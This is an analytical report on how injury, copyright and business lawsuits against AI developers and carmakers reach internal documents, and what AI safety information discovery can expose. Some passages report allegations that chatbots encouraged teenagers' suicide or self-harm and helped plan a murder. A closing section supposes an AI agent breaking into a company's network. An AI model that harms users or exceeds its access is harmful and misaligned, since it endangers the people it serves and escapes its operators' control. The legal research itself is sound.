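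In November 2021 Boeing admitted that it had built an airplane with an unsafe condition that caused the Ethiopian crash. In return, the families who signed the agreement gave up punitive damages. AviationPros quotes the agreement's main restriction: "The jury shall not hear evidence on issues of liability." The agreement also ended discovery into further wrongdoing by Boeing, but the families could still get material such as flight-recorder data, which would help show what the passengers had suffered.

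An admission of fault can limit which internal documents a company must disclose, because parties may demand only documents that matter to something still in dispute. Once a company admits fault, which engineer knew about a defect no longer affects how much compensation it owes, but it still affects punitive damages, which depend on how badly the company behaved. Boeing therefore needed the families to give up both punitive damages and the inquiry into who knew.

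In return, the families no longer had to prove fault, and Boeing agreed not to send foreign families' claims to their home countries, where damages would be far lower. It also promised not to blame the pilots, according to FlightGlobal. But Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, objected that top executives would no longer be deposed. His grandniece Samya Stumo died in the crash, and her family was one of only two suing Boeing that did not sign the agreement.

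Most families later settled confidentially. *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old* (Yamat, 2026) reports that two cases had reached verdicts by May 2026, for $28.45 million and $49.5 million, and that both juries decided only the amount of damages. The larger award went to Stumo's family. Refusing the agreement had not led to a public trial of Boeing's conduct.

This approach suits a company that is likely to lose on fault and knows roughly how many people can sue. Boeing faced claims over 157 deaths, and Nader said its insurers would pay the compensation. The maker of the chat app would risk much more by admitting its design was dangerous, because any of its users might rely on that admission.

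### Why some cases went further

Money and expertise clearly helped. Barr's team spent many months on Toyota's code, and the lawyers in Miami could afford to pursue one missing file for years. But resources don't explain why the Benavides case reached a verdict and others didn't. Schreiber was also preparing to try the Maldonado case, in which he said he would ask the jury for more than a billion dollars, and his firm represented the Mendoza family, but Tesla settled both cases.

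The type of victim doesn't explain it either. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes killed the driver, whom Tesla could blame for not paying attention. Benavides Leon was a bystander, but Maldonado and Story were bystanders too.

Evidence held outside the company had more effect on what became public. Cooper's expert could examine switches from other Cobalts, and the Florida police had kept the Autopilot computer, so the plaintiffs in both cases could check the company's answers. The Toyota case is an exception because the code had to come from Toyota. The method used in the Miami case may not work again, since the hacker who extracted the data says Tesla has tightened access and he couldn't get the same data from a crash today.

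The Benavides case went to trial because the two sides were far apart on the settlement amount and the plaintiffs refused Tesla's confidential offer. Tesla's stated policy of fighting lawsuits is a weaker explanation, because the company made that offer and has settled many other cases. A different family might have accepted the offer, and most of the evidence from the trial might then have stayed private.

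These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often companies settle before producing documents. People know about them because of a verdict, a recall or a widely reported death. The Uber settlement, for example, made the news because the crash had. The table at the start of this section would not include any families who settled quietly with carmakers before filing suit. The cases also can't show whether the files in the suits Tesla settled were worse than those in the suits it fought.

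A fuller count of lawsuits may be possible for driver assistance, because carmakers report crashes to federal regulators. Researchers could try to match each fatal crash with court records to see how many led to a suit and how far each one got. Tesla would be the hardest company to study because, according to Electrek, it redacts the description of the crash in 99.9 percent of its filings, while GM, Ford and Toyota redact almost none.

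## Injury suits against chatbot makers

In each of the first suits over injuries from chatbots, as in the crash suits, one family sued a company that could pay to end the case. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, and its partner Google agreed to settle several of these suits in January 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faces a much larger group of suits that looks more like the social media litigation.

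### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, some of which pose as romantic partners or therapists. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of using it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* describes her case as the first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company. Tech Justice Law represents Garcia together with the Social Media Victims Law Center.

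Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Both men had worked on chatbot technology at Google before starting the company in 2021, and both later returned there.

On May 21, 2025, the judge let most of the claims proceed. She ruled that the app could count as a product under product liability law, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. Google stayed in the case because Garcia had alleged that the company was closely involved in the technology behind the app.

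Character Technologies had also argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. The families' lawyers say the judge rejected this because chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. FIRE, a free-speech group, considers her analysis cursory. Its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* quotes her more narrowly, as "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, which left the company free to raise the argument again. But a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, so the company had to either go through discovery before appealing or settle.

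### How far discovery had gone

The best public evidence is in the court filings that Garcia attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her statement to a U.S. Senate subcommittee that September. In May the judge allowed 90 days of discovery on whether a Florida court had authority over the two founders. Garcia's lawyers sent Shazeer their requests a week later. By August 19 he had handed over about 430 documents, and the lawyers had scheduled his deposition for August 28.

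Garcia's next filing, on September 8, cites depositions of both founders. The citations run to page 131 of Shazeer's transcript and page 207 of De Freitas's, so both sessions were long. The discovery was supposed to be about who controlled the company, but the lawyers also questioned De Freitas about Sewell's own chats. Their exhibits include a pitch deck, an employment agreement and a license agreement.

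Garcia's lawyers had also obtained messages that her son, Sewell, wrote in the minutes before he died. Garcia told the senators that she could not read them herself because Character Technologies had claimed them as trade secrets.

The public learned much less. The public copy of the September filing quotes podcasts in which Shazeer described his approach, including "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can." It also describes a statement in which Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, says she warned colleagues in 2020 about the dangers of releasing large language models. Neither the podcasts nor the statement depended on the company's files. The copy leaves out much of what the founders said under oath, what the lawyers say the app lacked, and how much Shazeer made from the company's deal with Google.

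The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Shazeer's lawyers wrote that discovery had not produced "a scintilla of evidence" that he set up or used the company to defraud creditors or evade the law. Garcia's lawyers wrote that discovery had confirmed their allegations "in full." Outsiders can't read the missing passages, so they have little basis for judging which side is right.

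Garcia's lawyers called discovery "far from complete" in September, and the deadline to finish it was May 4, 2026. The filings attached to her testimony don't cover the four months before the settlement or show how many documents Character Technologies and Google had produced themselves.

Garcia's lawyers had read hundreds of documents and questioned both founders before they agreed to the settlement, so the defendants did not escape discovery by settling. But the settlement ended discovery about four months before the deadline. It also meant there would be no summary judgment motions or trial, which would have given the lawyers their best chance of making the evidence public.

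### The January 2026 settlement

The dispute over Shazeer's place in the case was still unresolved in December 2025. Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026) reports that on January 6, the parties to a similar suit in Texas jointly asked the judge to pause it because they expected a settlement to resolve the other cases too. Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* reports settlements in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. The Florida filing describes "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims," meaning that a neutral mediator had helped the parties agree on the main terms. The filings gave no amounts.

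Two months earlier, the lawyers had said in another court filing that they represented six families suing Character Technologies, including Garcia's. They also had several clients with unfiled claims against Character Technologies and other chatbot makers. If the settlement paid any of those clients, their claims ended without a public complaint, as the Herzberg family's claim against Uber did.

Some of the six suits were much newer than Garcia's. The Montoya family sued on September 15, 2025, less than four months before the settlement (Law360, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, 2025). Taken alone, their case probably settled early. But the family's lawyers had probably deposed the founders that summer. Even if a protective order kept Garcia's documents out of the new case, those lawyers would have known much more when they negotiated than the plaintiff does in the models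 of private information.

The Texas suit shows that discovery can also put pressure on a family. A mother identified as A.F. sued in December 2024, saying that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged her autistic teenage son to harm himself. In *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), she told the senators that the company forced the family into private arbitration under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which limited the company's liability to $100. She said the company then refused to take part in the arbitration, and later made her son sit for a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his treatment team's advice. This is only one side's account, but if it is accurate, a family might reasonably settle to spare a child more questioning, whatever the company's files contain.

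The companies may have settled to keep the founders' testimony out of open court. They may also have wanted to avoid a jury trial, or an appeals court ruling that chatbot output is not protected speech, which would have helped plaintiffs in later suits. Character.AI had barred users under 18 in October 2025, which limited future claims, as in Boeing's case, and made it less risky to settle the existing ones. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered most.

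In February, an Orlando law firm asked the court for a share of Garcia's settlement, saying that nobody had told it about the deal. Law360 reports that the judge ordered the firm to document its claim after a former attorney called the claim "baseless." The settlement was still pending then, seven weeks after its announcement. The dispute could reveal something about the amount, because the firm wants a percentage of it, but is very unlikely to reveal anything about how the chatbot worked.

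The Kentucky Attorney General has also sued Character Technologies and its founders, but not Google. The families' settlement can't stop a state from requesting the documents that Garcia's lawyers saw. Kentucky may be less willing than a family to settle before trial, since it was one of the four states that took Meta to trial in August 2026.

### The coordinated ChatGPT suits

In November 2025, the two groups that represent Garcia and the Lanier Law Firm asked California's Judicial Council to coordinate eight suits against OpenAI. According to the lawyers' summary, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the suits were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. All eight plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT's design made users psychologically dependent on it and that OpenAI had released it without reasonable testing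 or warnings.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the coordination request, which by then covered 12 suits, on February 3, 2026 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported coordination. The Raine family, whose 16-year-old son had died, and First County Bank, another plaintiff, opposed it. The case number of the Raines' suit suggests it was the oldest of the San Francisco group, so they probably had the most to lose by waiting for the others.

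The order paused all 12 suits until a permanent judge took over. Until then, nobody could file a motion to force OpenAI to produce documents or to challenge a complaint. The order made OpenAI's own earlier request for a pause unnecessary. But Murphy required the parties to keep negotiating over any discovery responses that one side considered inadequate. This suggests that OpenAI had already answered some requests, though it is unclear from the order how many, or whether the company had produced internal documents.

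Coordination helped OpenAI at first, because no plaintiff could get a court order for the company's files during the pause. In the longer run it should help the plaintiffs more, because they can share the cost of reviewing the terabytes of data their lawyers expected. A single family could not easily afford that review.

The permanent judge, Ethan Schulman, was in place by August, so the February pause should have ended under its own terms. He approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four co-lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he told them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay." It lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

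The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Lebanese family is suing over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib in April 2026. His father is the group's first plaintiff from the Middle East, so OpenAI's potential plaintiffs include non-Americans.

One of the main disputes is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability, the rule that a maker can owe damages for a defect even if it was careful. The Florida ruling that Character.AI could count as a product doesn't bind a California judge.

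If OpenAI won a ruling that ChatGPT is a service, it might still have to produce its files, because most of the plaintiffs also accuse it of negligence. A negligence claim depends heavily on what the company's employees knew and what they did about it, so the ruling could make internal safety documents more important to the remaining suits.

### Suits outside the San Francisco group

OpenAI also faces a wrongful-death suit in federal court over a man who killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the suit. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that related state suits would not resolve every claim in the federal one. A delay in the coordinated state suits in San Francisco therefore doesn't automatically delay discovery in the federal suit, and settling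 them wouldn't end it.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages, but that each state filed separately in its own courts.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety while selling a harmful product, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A state with a claim like this has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what was true, and the company's internal test results are an obvious source of evidence. The state doesn't have to find an injured resident and prove that the chatbot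 caused the injury.

The same week, private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco and a proposed class action in federal court over children's data. The four San Francisco suits are likely to join the coordinated group.

### Why OpenAI can't easily copy the Character.AI settlement

| | Character Technologies | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Private plaintiffs | Six families, by their lawyers' count in November 2025 | 33 coordinated suits, plus at least two in federal court |
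| Plaintiffs' lawyers | The same two groups for all six families | A court-approved team of 11 for the coordinated suits |
| States suing | Kentucky | Nine, eight of them with shared lawyers |
| Known discovery | Two founders' depositions and about 430 documents by September 2025 | Probably some responses before February 2026 |
| Known result | Settlement with the families | Suits still growing in number |

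Character Technologies and Google could end the families' suits by negotiating with one small team of lawyers, though each family still had to agree. If each of the six families had a 95 percent chance of accepting a reasonable offer, regardless of what the others did, all six would accept about 74 percent of the time. With 33 plaintiffs, the chance would fall to 18 percent, and adding nine states would lower it to 12 percent. The real odds are probably better, because plaintiffs with the same lawyers often settle together. But a single plaintiff who refuses can still ask for all the relevant files.

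The injuries in the ChatGPT suits also differ more than those in the suits against Character Technologies, which were about children. The plaintiffs include the families of teenagers and of a 48-year-old, as well as people who survived, so it would be harder to agree on a fair formula for dividing the money.

New claims are the larger problem for OpenAI. The company reported that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. At a hypothetical rate of one worthwhile claim per ten million users, about 70 people could sue, roughly twice the present number of plaintiffs. OpenAI can't know the actual rate, so it can't know how many people it would eventually have to pay. A generous settlement with the first 33 plaintiffs could also encourage others to sue.

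OpenAI could still negotiate one large deal with the states, as Meta did in August. The states share lawyers, so OpenAI could work out terms with one team and offer them to all eight. But Meta settled after discovery, while most of the states suing OpenAI filed only in October. The private suits would also continue even if the states settled.

The states could also insist that OpenAI publish documents, as Minnesota did with the tobacco companies, but they might not. West Virginia, one of the eight states, let Purdue's records stay sealed.

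## Copyright and business suits against AI developers

Publishers, authors and a wealthy businessman have gained much more access to AI companies' files than the families have. In disputes over property and control, OpenAI has had to hand over internal messages, parts of its president's journal and tens of millions of user conversations. Intellectual property is the largest category in Yu and Hutson's study of court opinions on AI, at about 29 percent.

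### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, according to Scripps News.

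The best-known document from the case is a journal in which Brockman called the nonprofit mission "a lie." The Next Web reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal when she refused to end the case before trial. The suit also revealed text messages between Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about OpenAI, which competes with both men's companies (SFist, 2026).

Jurors watched a recorded deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed approval from the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviews risky releases, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that the lawyer asked an expert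 witness to assume this was true, and the expert said a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct.

The release of GPT-4 in India also came up at the trial. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes it as one of the reasons the board briefly fired Altman in 2023. The article calls the pattern of Altman misleading the board "widely reported," so the trial may have added more sworn testimony than new information on that subject.

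Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep the broader debate over AI safety out of the trial. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Safety was relevant mainly as evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders had been honest with the nonprofit's board.

On May 18, the advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, but the journal and the depositions were already public.

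### Why Musk and OpenAI did not settle

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company, according to Ruwitch (2026).

If money had been the only issue, the two sides should have been able to settle. A 10 percent chance of paying $150 billion has an expected cost of $15 billion, and the defendants could have offered Musk a small part of that. But he had not asked for money for himself, and accepting a private payment would have supported OpenAI's argument that he was acting out of self-interest. The defendants could hardly grant his other demands, because two of them would have lost their jobs.

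Musk also owned a competitor, xAI. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* points out that he could benefit if the suit hindered OpenAI's business. A competitor may gain from the disruption of a long trial even if it loses, whereas a family suing over an injury usually gains nothing from one except the chance of winning.

Two days before the trial, Musk contacted Brockman about settling. Reuters' *Musk sought settlement with OpenAI before Oakland trial, filing shows* (2026) says Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, while The Next Web says he suggested that Musk drop his claims against the individuals. In both accounts, Brockman offered Musk nothing he had sued for. According to the court filing that disclosed the exchange, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America."

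By then a settlement could only have kept the witnesses from testifying. That still had some value for both sides, because Musk's conduct was criticized almost as much as Altman's.

### Chat logs, a journal and deleted books

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. Other news organizations and groups of authors also sued, and their suits are now in one multidistrict litigation in Manhattan. Judge Sidney Stein oversees it. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides most discovery disputes, and either side can ask Stein to overrule her.

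| What Wang ordered OpenAI to produce | Date of order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Slack messages and emails about training and the deletion of pirated books | October 1, 2025 | No reported reversal |
| 20 million ChatGPT conversations | November 2025 | Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026 |
| Messages with lawyers about the deletion | November 24, 2025 | Stein set the order aside on February 6, 2026 |
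| Another 88 million conversations | March 9, 2026 | OpenAI says the larger part was already open to inspection |
| Portions of Brockman's journal | March 9, 2026 | No reported reversal |

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) describes the first order, which came after Wang decided that most of the messages were not legal advice.

The publishers wanted the conversations to see how often ChatGPT repeats their articles nearly word for word, which both sides call regurgitation. They asked for 120 million. OpenAI proposed 20 million, then offered to search those for the publishers' content instead of handing them all over. Wang rejected that offer, partly because conversations unrelated to the publishers could bear on OpenAI's defense of fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Data Privacy + Security Insider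 (2026) explains that she thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were enough to protect users' privacy.

The *Times* and its allies, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), filed a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion says OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. According to the motion, Wang called the result "unusable," and OpenAI produced a more readable version in January. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied with the order and calls the demand an invasion of its users' privacy.

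The 88 million further conversations are connected to Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation. OpenAI's lawyers had told the court that the company had no ready way to search its conversations for the publishers' work. Wang (2026) found in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition* that the employee OpenAI chose to testify about this was not properly prepared. The News Plaintiffs say that when he testified again in April 2026, he admitted that OpenAI could run such searches and had already removed identifying details from 78 million conversations.

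OpenAI said in May that the set had been available for more than a year on a machine the plaintiffs were using to inspect training data. If so, the company had technically disclosed the set while arguing that it shouldn't have to. As with General Motors' missing form and Tesla's missing snapshot, plaintiffs may already have to know a lot to find material they are entitled to see.

In January 2026, Judge Wang largely rejected the publishers' and authors' requests to expand discovery, according to *Judge Mostly Rejects Discovery Requests In OpenAI MDL* (Weld, 2026).

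*ChatGPT Is Eating the World* (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, notes that the publishers knew to ask for the journal of OpenAI's president, Brockman, because it had come to light in Musk's suit. The first case helped later plaintiffs, as in Daughety and Reinganum's models. If Musk had settled before discovery, the publishers would have had to guess that the journal existed. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the order to produce the journal covers only parts of it.

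The authors were less successful in the dispute over the deleted books. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. OpenAI used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then deleted the two datasets in mid-2022. Its lawyers first told the authors that the company had deleted the datasets because nobody was using them, and later said the reasons were privileged. Wang ruled that OpenAI had lost the privilege, partly by changing its position and partly by denying that it had infringed willfully. Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, rejected each of her grounds, so the authors still can't read the lawyers' messages. OpenAI did recover versions of the datasets and gave them to the authors, who say they are incomplete.

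To keep those messages private, OpenAI told the court it would not argue at trial that it had believed its copying was legal. It thereby gave up its chance at a reduced award. Under copyright law, a court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement but can reduce the award to $200 if the infringer proves good faith.

That chance may never have been good, and the company may have wanted to protect legal advice on principle. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) says the messages could expose OpenAI to billions of dollars in damages if they show that it knowingly broke the law. A company can evidently give up a defense to keep messages secret during a lawsuit, without settling.

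On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organizations all asked Stein for summary judgment. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, about one in 830,000. The publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. PPC Land reports that much of what each side considers its strongest evidence is redacted. After nearly three years of litigation, the publishers' lawyers have a great deal of OpenAI's internal material, but the public can read only a little of it. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Stein had not ruled by November 2.

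### Anthropic settles and Meta wins

*Bartz v. Anthropic* did not settle early. Three authors accused Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, of training its models on pirated books. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the company could train on books it had bought, but that fair use did not excuse its library of pirated copies. He then certified a class of everyone whose books were in that library. The parties settled for $1.5 billion later that summer, a few months before the December trial date.

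Class certification greatly increased the damages Anthropic risked. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* reports that the settlement covered about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, damages would have been $75 billion. A jury would probably have awarded much less, but a company could reasonably pay 2 percent of the maximum to avoid the risk.

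By the time Anthropic settled, the public already knew from the ruling where the company had gotten the pirated books. The settlement mainly prevented testimony about who had approved the downloads and why. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the settlement also left the legal question open for other companies.

Alsup retired before the settlement was final, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). His successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, hesitated for months and pressed the lawyers to explain their fees, then approved the deal on July 20, 2026. She granted only part of the fee request, according to the title page of the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Her review concerned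 the money. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. The record included messages in which Meta employees discussed downloading pirated books, and a memo indicating that the question had been escalated to Zuckerberg. Months earlier, Chhabria had refused Meta's broad request to seal such material, concluding that it wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect itself from competitors. Despite these embarrassing messages, Chhabria ruled that Meta's training was fair use, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence that it would hurt the market for their books.

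OpenAI's page on the *Times* suit cites both rulings as support for fair use. It doesn't mention that Anthropic lost on the pirated copies.

### Licensing as a way out

Some copyright owners settled before a court had ruled on fair use. Universal Music sued the AI music company Udio in June 2024 and settled in October 2025 as part of a licensing agreement. The next month, Warner Music settled with Udio and Suno, another AI music company. It is unclear how many documents Udio and Suno had produced by then, but very little of their internal material became public.

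A license makes a copyright suit easier to settle because both sides gain from it. A record company gets continuing income and an AI company gets music it can lawfully use, so both may prefer a deal even if they disagree about who would win in court. A family suing an AI company over a child's death has nothing similar to license. The company can offer the family money, a change to the product or an apology, but only the change is of lasting use to the company.

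Licensing can also prevent a suit, in which case the publisher never sees the developer's files. OpenAI lists more than 20 publications as partners, including *The Atlantic* and those of Condé Nast and News Corp. OpenAI says it was also negotiating with the *Times* until the day it learned of the lawsuit.

### What carried these suits into discovery

The News Plaintiffs had the money to sustain a dispute over OpenAI's data that a family with one lawyer would probably have had to abandon. They count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences. Their lawyers and experts also flew across the country to search training data in a single controlled room in San Francisco.

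But wealth did not guarantee that a plaintiff could keep a suit going, and plaintiffs did not have to be wealthy to do so. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed xAI's own suit in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal its secrets. The authors who sued Anthropic were not billionaires, but their lawyers could afford to continue because copyright law sets damages per work, without requiring each author to prove a financial loss. Even at $3,000 each, half a million works come to $1.5 billion, which can pay for extensive document review.

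An injury suit is a riskier investment for a lawyer than a publisher's suit, because the lawyer has to show that the chatbot caused the harm and each client's history is different. The company can question a grieving parent or a sick teenager about that history, and A.F. told the Senate that Character Technologies did so. Publishers also have to answer questions and hand over documents, but not about anything as personal as a suicide attempt.

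Copyright suits also depend mainly on what the company did. Only OpenAI knows exactly which articles it copied, so the judge can't easily refuse to let the publishers suing it examine its records. Section 230, which platforms often use against injury claims, doesn't cover federal copyright claims.

Several of these plaintiffs also wanted something other than a payment. Musk wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose control of the company. The *Times* wants a say in how AI companies use its journalism. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) says a ruling could be very damaging to whichever industry loses. Both sides in that case may value a favorable precedent more than a confidential deal. Some injured plaintiffs also care about more than money, as the Benavides and Angulo families did in Miami, but few of them can afford to turn down a good offer.

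### How much of it concerned safety

The table sorts the main disclosures by subject. It relies on published rulings and news coverage, so it probably misses some trial exhibits.

| Suit | Training data, copying and corporate history | Safety testing, incidents and risk decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | Brockman's journal, the Musk and Zuckerberg texts, testimony about who wanted control | Testimony about a disputed safety review and the release of GPT-4 in India |
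| OpenAI copyright MDL | The 2018 download, the 2022 deletion, some details of Project Giraffe | None reported |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | The sources of the pirated books | None reported |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Messages and a memo about pirated books | None reported |

Four suits with unusually deep discovery produced about two disclosures on safety. Both arose in the same case, which the judge had said was not about safety, and both came mainly from witnesses describing disagreements among executives. Neither revealed what OpenAI's tests had found or how dangerous the models were. Murati's account is still valuable because she was a senior executive speaking under oath about whether the company followed its own review process, which outsiders have few other ways to check.

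In Project Giraffe, OpenAI tested its models, found that they could reproduce copyrighted text and built a filter to stop it. The project is the closest thing to a safety test in the copyright suits, since a company might test for dangerous medical advice in much the same way. The public version of the News Plaintiffs' motion shows that the project began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but most of what the tests found is redacted.

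The 20 million ChatGPT conversations may contain more about safety than anything else OpenAI produced in discovery. If one in a thousand came from a user in crisis, the publishers' lawyers would have 20,000 examples of how ChatGPT responded. But the lawyers are looking for newspaper articles, and the protective order governs what they can do with anything else they find.

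## Which AI safety information a lawsuit can reach

A plaintiff can demand only information relevant to the dispute, so the safety information that comes out in lawsuits depends on who has a claim and what the claim is about. The publishers suing OpenAI obtained 20 million conversations because the judge thought they could be relevant to copying and fair use. The publishers would have had a much harder time getting any research OpenAI had done on suicidal users, which has nothing to do with either issue.

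### Relevance and proportionality

The federal rules, reproduced in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, let a party obtain anything unprivileged that is relevant to "any party's claim or defense" and "proportional to the needs of ..." Older versions were broader, allowing requests about the whole subject matter of a suit. California's state courts, where most of the ChatGPT injury suits are, still use the broader wording.

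In the chat-app case, the family claims that late-night notifications harmed their child. The engineer's memo about the notifications is clearly relevant to that claim, but a test of whether the app's chatbot would explain how to make a bomb is not, even if the same engineer ran it in the same week.

To decide whether a request is proportional, the judge weighs six factors: the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. A 2015 amendment moved these factors into the definition of what parties may request (Allman, 2020).

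In a suit against an AI developer, the company has nearly all the information and far more money than the plaintiff. Both facts usually favor granting the plaintiff's request for documents, but the amount at stake may not. If searching and reviewing a company's safety tests would cost $2 million, a judge might well refuse the request in a suit worth $200,000. If 33 coordinated suits shared the same review, it would cost about $61,000 per suit.

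Apple's suit against OpenAI shows how the legal claim determines what discovery can reach. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that former employees had taken trade secrets to OpenAI to help it develop hardware. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that on October 13 the judge ordered the defendants to answer a limited set of requests on a fast schedule and allowed depositions of three individuals and of company representatives. Apple got this order quickly, about three months after suing, but its claim about hardware secrets gives it no reason to ask how OpenAI tests its models for danger.

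### Who could sue over each kind of information

| Safety information | Plausible plaintiff | Related case |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and harm to users | Injured users and their families | The coordinated ChatGPT suits |
| Launch decisions and skipped tests | Injured users, states, business partners | The ChatGPT suits, Musk v. OpenAI |
| Security incidents affecting outsiders | A company whose systems an AI agent broke into | Iowa's claim about agent testing overlaps |
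| Dangerous-capability tests | Victims of a crime that a model helped someone plan | The Tumbler Ridge suits |
| Misbehavior of unreleased models | Nobody with an injury yet, perhaps a dismissed employee | No clear example |
| Internal estimates of catastrophic risk | Nobody with an injury yet, perhaps investors or a state | No clear example |

User complaints are the easiest safety information to obtain in a lawsuit. If a family says a chatbot encouraged a suicide, earlier complaints about similar conversations help show what the company knew. Records of launch decisions are nearly as easy to obtain in a negligence suit like those over ChatGPT, because a skipped test is evidence of carelessness.

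People who never used the chatbot can sue too, but they may have more trouble getting past a motion to dismiss. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court agrees, the plaintiff may never see any of OpenAI's documents. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for killing her husband.

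A company that finds an AI agent inside its network would have a more conventional claim. It could ask for the agent's logs, the instructions the agent's operators gave it, and reports of similar break-ins. The company may not want to sue, because a suit would also open its own security records to the AI developer. A customer whose data the agent exposed would have less to lose by suing.

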